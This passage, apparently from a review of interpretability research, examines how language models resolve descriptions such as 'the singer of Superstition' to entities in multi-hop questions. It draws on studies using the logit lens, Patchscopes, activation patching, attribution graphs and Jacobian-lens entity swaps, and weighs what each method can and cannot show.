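In "the performer of Imagine", the model has already read "performer" when it reaches the title, so it can resolve the description there. In "Imagine's performer", the title comes first, so the model's state at "Imagine" is the same whether the next word is "performer", "producer" or "length". At that point the model can add facts about the song to its representation, but it can't select Lennon until it reaches the relation. It therefore has to resolve the description at a later token, which must retrieve the facts it needs from the anchor, "Imagine".

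Word order also affects the measurements. Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to the relation words in one-hop questions did more damage, and across more layers, when those words came before the anchor. They suspect this is partly an artefact, because GPT-style models depend heavily on the first token and blocking access to it usually hurts performance. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the stages at which the relation and the anchor influence the model are less distinct when the relation comes first.

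Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, studied the possessive order in detail, with questions such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". Here the anchor is Mozart, the described entity is his mother Maria, and the answer is Leopold. Yu and colleagues wanted to know which neurons, at which tokens, push the model towards its prediction. They scored a neuron in a deep layer by how much it raises the log probability of the predicted word s:

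importance = log p(s | h + v) − log p(s | h),

where h is the incoming state and v is what the neuron adds to it. They then scored the earlier MLP neurons by how strongly they activate the 300 most important attention neurons. Adding up these scores by layer and token shows where the prediction comes from.

In 889 one-hop questions that Llama 2 7B answered correctly, they found four stages. At the anchor, MLP neurons add facts about Mozart and attention neurons then extract attributes, including both Maria and Leopold. At the relation and at the last token, MLP neurons process these attributes further, and deeper attention and MLP neurons select the one that fits. In line with this, the states at "Mozart's" did not distinguish the correct parent from the wrong one, while the states at "mother" and at the last token increasingly did. The knowledge involved in the first two stages lay roughly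 in layers 7 to 20, and the knowledge for selecting the right person in layers 20 to 31. (*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds the described entity at the relation's token as well, by layer 5 of a model trained on such questions.)

The late layers at "mother" thus hold a state that favours the word "Maria". That would be useful if the text continued with "is" and then the answer. But the question is about her spouse, and the state at "mother" can't reflect this because "spouse" comes later. If the model copies information from the late layers at "mother" to the last token, it also copies the push towards "Maria".

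This shows up in the errors Llama 2 7B makes. Yu and colleagues compared how it ranked three candidate answers on 568 questions in which all three entities are people. It ranked the correct answer (Leopold, in the example) highest in 52.3% of them and the described entity (Maria) highest in 42.4%. In the remaining 5.3%, the top answer was the one that results from skipping the first relation, here Mozart's own wife Constanze. When the model wrongly gave the described entity, the relation's token had a stronger influence on the prediction than in correct cases.

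The model can therefore give the wrong answer partly because it has resolved the description correctly. Yu and colleagues think this partly agrees with the idea that the model resolves the entity too late. When the last token comes to represent Maria at about layer 28, the few remaining layers do retrieve some information about her spouse. The probability of "Leopold" rises, but the probability of "Maria" rises more. On their account, the late layers do contain the second fact, but "Maria" is already more probable than "Leopold" when they retrieve it.

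To fix this, they added an attention step that lets a low layer read from higher ones, after which the model processes the question again. With this step at the sixth layer, accuracy on the two-hop dataset rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B, and three other models improved by similar amounts. Some of the gain could come from the extra training that the added step needed. But when Yu and colleagues examined the Mozart question, they found that the step had learned to bring the state at "mother" from layers 27 to 30 into layer 6 at the last token. This works much like back-patching, except that the information also moves from one token to another.

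### Answers that appear before the described entity

If models always worked through a question one fact at a time, each described entity should become readable before the answer that depends on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this on questions that need up to four facts, with one description nested inside another. They applied Biran and colleagues' Patchscopes procedure to GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B. They analysed questions that the model answered correctly and whose individual facts it could also recall.

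In Llama 3, the described entity in two-hop questions first appeared at the anchor's last token, around layer 4.6 on average. The answer appeared later, as expected, at the end of the question around layer 10.1. In four-hop questions, the average order reversed, with the final answer appearing around layer 4.2 and the first described entity around layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this *layer-order inversion*. In GPT-J, the first described entity still came before the answer in four-hop questions, on average at layer 5.4 against layer 9.5.

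Because averages can hide variation, the researchers also counted individual questions for Llama 3. Among the questions where both entities could be recovered, the answer came strictly first, contrary to the expected order, in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions.

Liu and colleagues explain the inversion by two processes. In the first, early MLP layers recall many associated facts at once, at every token and from whatever context is available there. The end of a question can thus bring a likely answer to mind (as "the spouse of a famous musician" might suggest Yoko Ono) before the model has identified anyone. In the second, deeper attention layers select the relevant material from what the earlier layers have recalled. They treat the probability of an answer as a sum over routes. For the question about "Imagine", their formula amounts to this:

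P(Ono) ≈ P(stepwise) × P(Lennon | Imagine, performer) × P(Ono | Lennon, spouse) + P(direct) × P(Ono | direct) + other routes.

Resolving the description contributes to the first term but not to the second. A correct answer can come from either, or from both together.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the early recall at the end of the question affects the output. They replaced individual states with corrupted ones, taken from a run in which they had added noise to the anchor, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, corrupting early-layer states at the last few tokens lowered the probability more than corrupting those at the anchor, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the last few tokens mattered much less than the anchor. This is awkward for the strongest reading of the inversion, because Llama 3 is the model in which the answer became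 readable first, yet the early answer seems to have had comparatively little influence on its output.

The early readings also call for some caution because, as Liu and colleagues note, Patchscopes can generate common entities, such as countries and cities, almost at random from early states. A chance match can therefore make an entity seem to appear in an earlier layer than it does. When they kept only the outputs most similar to the question, the inversion in four-hop questions persisted, but under one of the two filters it shrank to 5.9 against 5.8. Unlike Biran and colleagues, they did not remove questions that a model could answer from part of the wording, so some answers may have been easy to guess without resolving any description.

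They also reinterpret the earlier interventions. On their view, back-patching works because it strengthens the early recall of the answer, and blocking attention to the description does harm because it weakens that recall. These explanations fit the data about as well as the original ones. The editing experiments are harder to explain this way, because they show that the most useful layer for a fact depends on which step uses it.

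The part of the account about resolution is the best supported. Liu and colleagues also find the first described entity in early layers at the anchor's last token, often more frequently than any other entity in the chain. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained on multi-hop questions learned a strict order, handling the first steps in shallow layers and the later steps in deeper ones, and relied on the intermediate entities for the answer. The account is wrong, however, to assume that a pretrained model must finish resolving the description before it can favour an answer. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of resolution than the early-then-late account implied, even when the described entity is readable somewhere in the model.

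### The attention heads that pass the entity on

When the model does use the described entity, attention has to carry information about it to the last token. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) searched for the attention heads that do this in two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They asked the same two-hop questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. An example is "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?", where the described entity is Canada.

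They reasoned that a head which passes on a resolved entity should matter when the model has to work out that the country is Canada, and should matter less when the question names Canada. For each head they estimated its importance, I, in three kinds of question and combined the results:

score = z(I first hop) + z(I two-hop) − z(I second hop).

The first-hop question asks for Harper's country, the two-hop question for the capital of that country, and the second-hop question for the capital of Canada. The function z puts the three estimates on a common scale. Kim and colleagues took the heads that scored highly in all five languages as candidates for a general set. They then replaced each candidate's output with its average output and kept the head only if this made the correct answer less likely. The final set had 70 heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen, out of 5,120 in each model. In Llama, most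 of the heads they identified were in layers 14 to 38 of 80, while in Qwen they were most concentrated in layers 47 to 57.

Disabling the whole general set of heads raised the negative log probability of the correct answer by between 0.84 and 2.07, depending on the model and language. An increase of 2.07 means the probability fell to about an eighth of what it was. Disabling the same number of random heads from the same layers raised it by at most 0.053. The effect of disabling the general set was 39 to 89 times as large.

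This makes it very likely that the heads matter for two-hop questions, but it is less clear that they carry the described entity. Kim and colleagues report the effect of disabling them only on two-hop questions. Disabling heads that help with any factual question in this format would also have a far larger effect than disabling random ones. The subtraction in the score should exclude many such heads, but ranking heads by their two-hop importance alone gives nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.96). Disabling the same heads when the question names Canada instead of describing it would be a more direct test.

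They also doubled the output of the general heads on questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language. This corrected 37% to 52% of the errors in Llama and 12% to 35% in Qwen, compared with averages of 10% and 5% for random heads. The facts were evidently available in the models. But the same change made more than a tenth of the previously correct answers wrong, so it is more useful as evidence about the mechanism than as a way to fix errors.

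The search also produced separate sets of heads for Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, which hardly overlap. On average, two sets share 1.7% of their combined heads in Llama and 5.7% in Qwen. Kim and colleagues conclude that both models combine a general set with language-specific ones. They built the general set from heads that scored highly in all five languages, so it belongs to all five by definition. The evidence for it therefore depends on what happened when they disabled or amplified it.

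The evidence for the language-specific sets is weaker, particularly in Llama. A head could qualify only if Patchscopes recovered the described entity from its layer's hidden state at least once in several trials. When Kim and colleagues required three successes, 13 Japanese heads and one Korean head remained in Llama, and none for Chinese or Spanish. In Qwen, 49 of the 87 Korean heads remained. In both models, disabling the original language-specific sets did more harm than disabling random heads, but less than disabling the general set.

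*Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes what languages share. In the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, 70% of the ten most important heads were the same for English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. This is compatible with the result from Kim and colleagues, who removed the shared heads before looking for language-specific ones. But a shared head can do different things in different languages. For a question about the capital of Anna Faris's country, Sun and colleagues found a head that picked up neurons for America in English but neurons for Canada in Italian, and the model's Italian answer was "Toronto". When they strengthened the America neurons and weakened the Canada ones, the Italian answer changed to "Washington". Training only the 40 most important heads on Japanese examples raised accuracy from 10% to 20% in Japanese and from 20% to 22% in Italian.

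## How closely the description's state matches the name's state

Patchscopes can often recover the name "John Lennon" from the model's state at the end of "the performer of Imagine". This doesn't show how closely that state resembles the one the model forms when it reads "John Lennon". The two states could be nearly interchangeable, or the description's state could hold just enough information about Lennon to recover his name. Researchers started with the easier question of whether they could read the name from the description's state at all.

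### Reading out the name

Yang and colleagues tested this in 2024 on LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which are now several generations old. They generated 45,595 two-hop questions from Wikidata, covering 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer" and "birth city of novel's author". At the last token of each description, they computed the recall score, which is the logit-lens measure for the first token of the entity's name.

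A name's score with a single description means little, because "John" is more likely than "Mylène" in most texts. Each description was therefore compared with an altered one. The success rate is the share of questions in which the name scores higher with the original description than with the altered one, with 0.5 expected by chance.

They altered the descriptions in two ways. First, they swapped the anchor, so that "the singer of 'Superstition'" became "the singer of 'Thriller'". This controls for the possibility that "Stevie" scores well after any request for a singer. Second, they kept the song and swapped the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", which controls for a general association between the song and Stevie Wonder. The table gives the success rate at each model's best layer and the number of question types that exceeded 0.8 at their own best layer.

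| | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 13B | LLaMA 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, anchor swapped | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Success rate, relation swapped | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Types above 0.8, anchor swapped | 18 of 52 | 25 of 52 | 34 of 52 |
| Types above 0.8, relation swapped | 21 of 52 | 27 of 52 | 38 of 52 |

With this many questions, chance can't explain an overall rate of 0.63, let alone 0.78. The rate for relation swaps rose most in the largest model, which suggests that its states depend more on which relation to the song the phrase describes. But the rate measures only the direction of each difference, so a tiny increase in the score counts as much as a large one.

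Some of the relation swaps are also too easy. For example, one swap replaces "the company founded by" a person with "a critic of" that person, so a state that held only "some company" could pass. Other swaps are much closer, such as replacing a company's chief executive with its chief financial officer, or a person's spouse with their father.

Some anchor swaps are uninformative because the score uses only the first token. In this dataset, John Wilson founded the University of Mumbai and Joseph Chamberlain the University of Birmingham. Both universities' names begin with "University", so swapping the founders can't show whether the model has identified Mumbai's university.

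In the 7B model, the success rate for anchor swaps peaked in the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's actual prediction for the next word. A rate of 0.71 there means the model is usually more likely to write "Stevie" after "the singer of 'Superstition'" than after "the singer of 'Thriller'". This is evidence that the model has stored the fact, but we could have learned that from its output alone. The peak for relation swaps, in layer 20 of 32, is more informative about the internal computation.

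Yang and colleagues checked their recall score by changing the 7B model's state in the direction that raised the score fastest. In most middle and late layers, this usually made the model more likely to write the name after a comma, as in "the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder". They took this as indirect evidence that the score tracks recall of the entity. We would equally expect this result if the score measures a readiness to write the name.

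The results therefore support only the weakest of the three claims, that some information about the name can be read from the description's state. They can't show how similar that state is to the name's.

### Different wordings of one description

Yang and colleagues wrote a single template for each relation, so every singer in their data is described as "the singer of" something. If the model resolves descriptions, it should identify the same entity when the description is worded differently. Two studies of ordinary objects tested part of this with the reverse-dictionary task, in which the model receives a definition and must supply the word.

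In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 15 models prompts with examples that each consisted of a description, an arrow and a word. Each prompt ended with a new description and an arrow, and they compared the model's next words with the object's name and its synonyms. The objects came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 concrete things with definitions. With 24 examples in the prompt, accuracy ranged from 46.5% in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters to 78.3% in LLaMA 2 13B.

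The researchers used the model's final state at the arrow to represent each object. To test whether these states reflected what the objects were, they sorted 1,112 objects into 18 categories, such as animals, tools and furniture. For each object, they averaged the states of the other objects in each category and assigned the object to the category with the nearest average. This put 88% to 92% of objects in the right category, depending on the model, compared with only 57% to 76% when they used states from the end of the description, just before the arrow.

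That gap matters for descriptions inside longer sentences, where no arrow follows. The arrow signals that a name should come next, and much of the order in the states may depend on that signal. The state at the arrow also seems to depend heavily on the word the model is about to write. When every example paired a description with the wrong word, five of the models still named at least 24% of the objects, and their states gave the right category in 84% to 91% of cases. The other ten named fewer than 7% of the objects, and their category accuracy fell to between 39% and 82%.

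The study also includes states for names. A bare word, with no context, gave the right category for only 32% to 71% of objects. When Xu and colleagues put words on both sides of the arrow, so that the model had to repeat each one, most models reached between 66% and 87%. The format of the prompt therefore accounts for much of the difference between descriptions and names, so the low scores for bare words don't show that descriptions produce better representations.

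The results for descriptions and repeated words were even closer when the researchers trained classifiers to predict individual properties, such as whether the thing lives under water. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.8 for descriptions and only slightly lower for repeated words in most models. The two kinds of state therefore contain many of the same facts, though the classifiers may have found them in different parts of the vector.

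The follow-up study by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used 67 models and concentrated on LLaMA 3 70B. With 24 examples, that model named 89.5% of the THINGS objects from their original definitions. Its accuracy was 83.0% on new definitions that GPT-3.5 wrote, three for each object. Shuffling all the words of the original definitions reduced accuracy from 89.5% to 77.5%, so much of the task needs only the right words, in any order.

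The output is therefore fairly stable when the wording changes. But accuracy is measured on the words the model writes, and two quite different states can lead to the same word. The model could produce "moon" for both "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" even if its states for them had little else in common.

For their other main result, Xu and colleagues measured how similar the states for every pair of objects were, then correlated these similarities across prompts with different examples. The correlation with a 120-example prompt was 0.80 for a prompt with one example and 0.97 for a prompt with 24. The descriptions stayed the same across prompts, so the result measures the effect of the surrounding examples, not how closely a description's state matches a name's. The method compares only relations between objects, so if one prompt applied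 the same rotation to every vector, the correlation would still be perfect even though no state matched its counterpart. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that models may not use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

Cárdenas Piepereit directly compared the states for two wordings of the same object's description. The study covers 200 concrete nouns, each with a description and a paraphrase that share very few words, and three small models (Qwen2 0.5B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Phi-3-mini). Each text's state was the average over its own tokens, which a later request for a name cannot affect. For each object, the study ranked all 200 paraphrases by their similarity to the object's description and measured how high its own paraphrase ranked.

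The score is the reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Averaged over the middle layers, it was 0.70 in Qwen, 0.84 in SmolLM2 and 0.86 in Phi-3. Random ordering would give about 0.03, and the models' input vectors, before any layer has acted on them, gave between 0.26 and 0.33. So the layers bring two wordings of one description close together. The same study also examined whether they bring the description close to the name.

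### Comparing the description with the name

For this comparison, Cárdenas Piepereit gave each model three worked examples and a description, followed by "This object is called". The description's state was taken at "called". The name's state was taken at the last token of the name in a short prompt with no description, such as "This object is called corkscrew".

The correct name competed with ten control names. These had about the same number of tokens and were about equally familiar to the model, so a match couldn't come from a common word simply being closer to everything. The similarity measure includes a further correction for states that lie near many others:

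similarity(d, n) = 2 cos(d, n) − r(d) − r(n),

where d is the description's state, n is a name's state, r(d) is the average cosine between d and its ten nearest name states, and r(n) is the average cosine between n and its ten nearest description states. The score is again the reciprocal rank, and random guessing among 11 names gives (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/11) / 11, or about 0.27.

The experiment used the descriptions, the paraphrases and, for 177 of the nouns, definitions from the dictionary database WordNet. At the best layer, the scores were 0.73 to 0.76 in Qwen, 0.88 to 0.90 in SmolLM2 and 0.87 to 0.91 in Phi-3. Choosing the best layer after the fact can't explain scores this high, because when Cárdenas Piepereit shuffled which name counted as correct, the best layer scored above 0.33 less than 5% of the time.

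A score of 0.91 means that the correct name was usually the closest of 11, not that the two vectors are 91% alike. The closest name could still be some way off. The choice of control names matters even more. They match the correct name in familiarity and length but not in meaning, so most of them name quite different things. A state that represented only "a small kitchen tool" would probably be closer to "corkscrew" than to any of ten random objects.

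There is therefore good evidence for the middle claim, that a description produces a state similar to the name's, at least in the kind of thing the state represents. The scores alone can't show that the state distinguishes a corkscrew from other kitchen tools. The match also appears fairly late. The scores were only 0.36 to 0.42 halfway through the layers and 0.68 to 0.90 three quarters of the way through.

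Cárdenas Piepereit tested whether the two states are similar only because the model is ready to write the name after "called". The test removed two directions from the description's state, the one that promotes the name's first token in the output and the one that corresponds to the name's input vector. The best scores fell by less than 0.02. The simplest version of this explanation is therefore probably wrong, although information about a word can lie in more than two directions.

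### Copying the state into a naming prompt

Activation patching can show whether the description's state affects what the model writes. Cárdenas Piepereit ran a second prompt that ended in "Description: this object. This object is called", which gives no clue to the object, and replaced its state at "called" with the one from the prompt with the real description. The effect was measured as the change in the log probability of the full name.

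Another version used the word "thing", repeated to match the length of the real description, as the uninformative description. It then replaced the states at all of those tokens with the states from the real description. This had much larger effects in the middle layers, but they prove little. Copying every token's state amounts to moving the whole description into the new prompt, and the remaining layers can compute the name from it, so a description of a corkscrew will make "corkscrew" more likely than a description of a bicycle does.

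A stricter comparison uses a *hard negative*, an object close in meaning, such as a kettle for a teapot. If a state held only "a vessel for hot water", the kettle's description would make "teapot" almost as likely as the teapot's own description does. The gain over the hard negative therefore measures the information that distinguishes the two objects.

The table shows gains for the main set of descriptions halfway and three quarters of the way through the layers. The gains are in *nats*, units of the natural logarithm, so a gain of 1 multiplies the name's probability by about 2.7.

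| State copied | Compared with | Qwen2 0.5B | SmolLM2 1.7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only "called" | Other objects' descriptions | 0.11 → 4.58 | 0.06 → 5.73 | 0.15 → 13.11 |
| Only "called" | Hard negative | −0.02 → 0.70 | −0.01 → 0.81 | −0.20 → 4.28 |
| All description tokens | Other objects' descriptions | 7.54 → 1.99 | 13.82 → 3.93 | 16.61 → 1.11 |
| All description tokens | Hard negative | 1.34 → 0.64 | 3.05 → 0.85 | 3.86 → 0.03 |

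Halfway through the layers, the state at "called" has almost no effect on the name. Three quarters of the way through, it has a large effect, but most of that comes from information about the general kind of object. In Qwen and SmolLM2, the near neighbour's description produces about 85% of the gain that the object's own description does, and the object's own description makes the correct name roughly twice as likely as the neighbour's does. In Phi-3, the neighbour's description produces about two thirds of the gain, and the object's own description makes the correct name about 70 times as likely.

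The gains from copying all the description tokens change in the opposite direction: they are largest halfway through the model and have mostly disappeared by three quarters. Both patterns make sense if attention moves the relevant information from the description to "called" between those two points. Before then, the information is still at the description's tokens, so replacing the state at "called" does nothing. Afterwards, the information is already at "called", and the attention layers that would have read new states at the description's tokens have already run. In two-hop questions, too, the described entity appears at the end of the description well before it appears at the last token.

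A study that looked only at "called" could place the match between description and name too late, because the model may identify the object earlier, at the description's own tokens. Cárdenas Piepereit tested single-token copying only at "called". The results also don't establish when the process begins. Some statistical tests detected an effect as early as layer 1, but in those cases the effects in the first nine layers never exceeded 0.02 nats, about a 2% change in the name's probability.

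Unlike the similarity scores, the late single-token gains are causal evidence that one state formed from a description can make the model write the right name. They don't show that the model can use the description's state in place of the name's. The experiment replaced a state from an empty description, not one from a name, and the model only had to use the new state to write the name. A state could pass this test without helping the model answer what the object is made of or who invented it.

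### Objects the model fails to name

A model may fail to name an object because it hasn't worked out what the description refers to, or because it has worked that out but can't produce the word. Cárdenas Piepereit looked for cases of the second kind by finding objects that the model didn't name from the description, although it could pick the right description out of four when given the name. There were 65 in Qwen, 33 in SmolLM2 and 39 in Phi-3.

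The study paired objects that the model did not name with objects that it did, matching them for similar familiarity, word frequency, name length and description length. This left 15 pairs for Qwen, 30 for SmolLM2 and 34 for Phi-3. In all three models, copying all the description tokens raised the probability of the correct name less for the unnamed objects. The gain over other objects' descriptions was 1.5 to 2.5 nats smaller, a factor of about 5 to 12. The gain over the hard negative was also smaller, but clearly so only in Phi-3.

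Some difference of this kind was bound to appear, because the copied description gives the model another attempt at naming the object, and the unnamed objects are those it had already failed to name. The similarity scores are more interesting because they don't require the model to produce a word. They did not differ significantly between named and unnamed objects in any of the models, and in Phi-3 they were nearly equal, at 0.605 and 0.625. With so few pairs, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference, and Qwen's scores were 0.13 lower for the unnamed objects. Information about the name is therefore still present for objects that a model can't name, though it is weaker.

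In Phi-3, an unnamed object's description matched its own paraphrase about as well as a named object's did (0.87 against 0.83). In SmolLM2, the match was worse for unnamed objects (0.78 against 0.93), though the estimate is uncertain and part of the gap was already present in the input vectors. If the pattern in Phi-3 holds up, a model can form a stable representation of the object a description refers to without being able to retrieve the object's name. Morand and colleagues' results on names suggest the same.

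### Why the methods disagree

Cárdenas Piepereit also applied the logit lens and a version of Patchscopes to the same states. The table compares these two methods with the similarity measure. All figures are reciprocal ranks among 11 names, and chance is 0.27.

| Method | Layer | Qwen2 0.5B | SmolLM2 1.7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the name's state | Halfway | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
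| | Three quarters | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Logit lens | Halfway | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| | Three quarters | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| | Last | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Patchscopes | Best | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The first two methods give different results because the logit lens can find a name only once the state is in the form that the model's output step uses, and the last layers do much of that conversion. The similarity measure compares the state with another internal state from the same layer, so it can detect the name earlier. Three quarters of the way through SmolLM2's layers, similarity almost always ranked the correct name first or second, while the logit lens did only slightly better than guessing.

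More strangely, Patchscopes barely beat chance at any layer in Cárdenas Piepereit's tests, although Biran and colleagues had often recovered the described entity with it. Biran and colleagues used larger models and a far more permissive procedure, which counted one success among many attempts as enough. Cárdenas Piepereit inserted each state only at the layer it came from and looked at the first token of the name.

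Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because the patching experiment used the same states. Inserting them at "called", at the same depth, made the correct name far more likely, while inserting them at the placeholder in the Patchscopes prompt had almost no effect on the name's rank. The two tests score the name differently, but the Patchscopes prompt is the likelier cause of the different results. The layers after the insertion process the state together with the surrounding text, and the small models could apparently turn the state into a name after "This object is called" but not in the Patchscopes prompt. A negative result from Patchscopes is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't resolved a description. Cárdenas Piepereit leaves open which method comes closest to what the model itself uses.

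### From objects to individuals

All of the direct comparisons here use common nouns, and individuals may be harder. A definition of a corkscrew includes most of what makes something a corkscrew. The model can combine "a tool", "a spiral" and "removes the stopper from a bottle" into a state that resembles the one for the name, because the name's state contains the same properties. The description "the singer of 'Superstition'" gives only one song, so to reach a state like the one for Stevie Wonder's name, the model has to retrieve a stored fact and then add others that the phrase doesn't suggest, such as his birthplace and his mother.

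The materials are a smaller concern. AI agents wrote the 200 items and their descriptions, and may have phrased them in ways that suit language models. But the WordNet definitions, which the agents did not write, gave nearly the same scores (0.73 in Qwen, 0.88 in SmolLM2 and 0.87 in Phi-3). The size of the models is harder to dismiss. The largest, Phi-3-mini, ran with its weights rounded to 4 bits, and Cárdenas Piepereit warns against assuming that the conclusions carry over to other models. In Yang and colleagues' results, the name became easier to read from the description as the models grew.

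For individuals, the hard negative would be someone who shares most of Stevie Wonder's general properties, such as Marvin Gaye, another American soul singer who recorded for the same label in the same years. Comparing against ten singers chosen for the length and familiarity of their names would be a much weaker test, because a state that represented only "American soul singer of the 1970s" might pass it.

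## Whether the model uses the description as it uses the name

Cárdenas Piepereit's patching tests showed that a description's state can make a model write the right name. They did not show whether the model can also use the entity as it can after reading the name. If the model represents the same entity after reading "the singer of 'Superstition'" as after reading "Stevie Wonder", then changing that representation, without changing the text, should change every answer that depends on it. The model should also answer questions about the singer of "Superstition" as accurately as it answers the same questions about Stevie Wonder, provided it knows who sang the song.

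To test whether the answer changes, researchers replace one entity with another in the hidden states. If the model then gives the specific answer that the new entity implies, that is stronger evidence than if it only stops giving the right answer.

A swap can still succeed for the wrong reason if the inserted material already contains the new answer, because the later layers then don't need to compute it. A very strong intervention may also show what the model can do with an entity rather than what it normally does.

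### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The model answered "Austin". The anchor entity is Dallas, and the described entity is Texas.

The researchers traced the computation with an *attribution graph*, the method from Ameisen and colleagues' *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers, made of 30 million features, and labelled features by reading passages in which they were active. For a given prompt, they kept the original model's attention weights and added correction terms wherever the replacement's results differed from the original's. This let them calculate how much each active feature raised or lowered later features and the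 output. They then pruned the network to its most important parts and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that push the model to name a capital. The Texas and name-a-capital features then both promote "Austin", partly through features specific to that word.

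The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it on the original model by inhibiting one group of features at a time. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the name-a-capital group, and the model gave other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened the name-a-capital group but largely spared the Texas group. When they inhibited the name-a-capital group, the model wrote words that were not capitals. They had fixed the groups before measuring these effects. Because the procedure forces features in earlier layers to behave as the graph predicts, some of the agreement between features is automatic, and the changes in the model's answers are better evidence than the changes in its features.

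For the swap, they repeated the analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching set of features for California. Then, in the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". Since they had switched on features for California and not the ones that promote "Sacramento", later layers must have combined California with the request for a capital.

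Swaps with other places also worked, but those where the new place was not a US state needed a larger injection. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for these places fit less naturally into the computation already under way. If so, the later layers in this prompt may be set up to read a US state rather than any place with a capital.

The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas. The model therefore has some tendency to answer "Austin" without resolving the description, and we can't tell from the correct answer alone which route produced it. After the swap, the model answered "Sacramento" even though the direct route was still there. But inhibiting a feature here meant setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activity, which ordinary text probably never does. This may have suppressed "Austin" as well as removing Texas. The experiment shows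 that the model can get from a state to its capital in this way, but not how much of the normal answer depends on Texas.

It also doesn't show how common such circuits are. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from the successes.

### Reading an entity that the text never names

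In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) ran swaps on many more questions and in newer Claude models. They used the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which doesn't require training or labeling a set of features.

Where the logit lens leaves out the remaining layers, the J-lens replaces them with an estimate of their average effect. Suppose we change one number in the state at token t slightly. The later layers carry the change forward, so the final states at t and at later tokens change slightly too. The Jacobian is the matrix that records all these effects, from every number in the earlier state to every number in the final one. Gurnee and colleagues computed it on 1,000 passages of varied text and took the average:

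J(l) = average of ∂h(t′, final) / ∂h(t, l), over passages, tokens t and tokens t′ ≥ t.

They then read a state as

softmax(W · norm(J(l) · h(i, l))),

where W is again the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's rescaling step. If J(l) is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, this is the logit lens. Because the average includes later tokens, the J-lens can find words that the model might write at some later point, and not only the next word. That suits a described entity, whose name the model may never write. Averaging over unrelated passages also filters out effects peculiar to one text.

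For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. For another prompt, the J-lens shows "color", then the described entity "Mars", then the answer "red", in successively later layers. The logit lens also finds "Mars" and "red", but produces meaningless fragments in earlier layers.

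An outside explainer, *J-Space* (2026), repeats the spider example on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google with 34 layers. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layers 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26. This is a single prompt, but it shows that the readings are not unique to Claude.

Across a larger set of two-hop questions, the J-lens was only modestly better than the logit lens at finding the described entity. Its advantage was clearer in interventions, where removing the J-lens's direction for the entity changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's direction.

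The J-lens shows almost nothing intelligible in roughly the first third of the layers. Biran and colleagues, using Patchscopes on other models, usually found the described entity within that first third. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers lack such content or hold it in a form their lens can't decode. The Patchscopes results are some reason to suspect that the early layers do hold it, though Patchscopes can finish resolving a description by itself.

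### Exchanging one unnamed entity for another

The J-lens assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary at every layer. To exchange a spider for an ant, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of each direction a state contained (call the amounts a and b) and traded the two:

h′ = h + (b − a) · v(spider) + (a − b) · v(ant).

The exchange changes the state only along these two directions. The researchers made it at every token and in a range of layers, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

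They then tried 50 two-hop questions, each time picking the new entity at random from the same category as the old one. A swap counted as a success only if the new entity's answer became the model's top answer. This happened in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The direction for "spider" might contain a little of the direction for "8", in which case swapping the entity would also insert the new answer. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. If the entity swap worked only through a hidden answer, both swaps should take effect in the same layers, but the entity swap took effect about 17% earlier.

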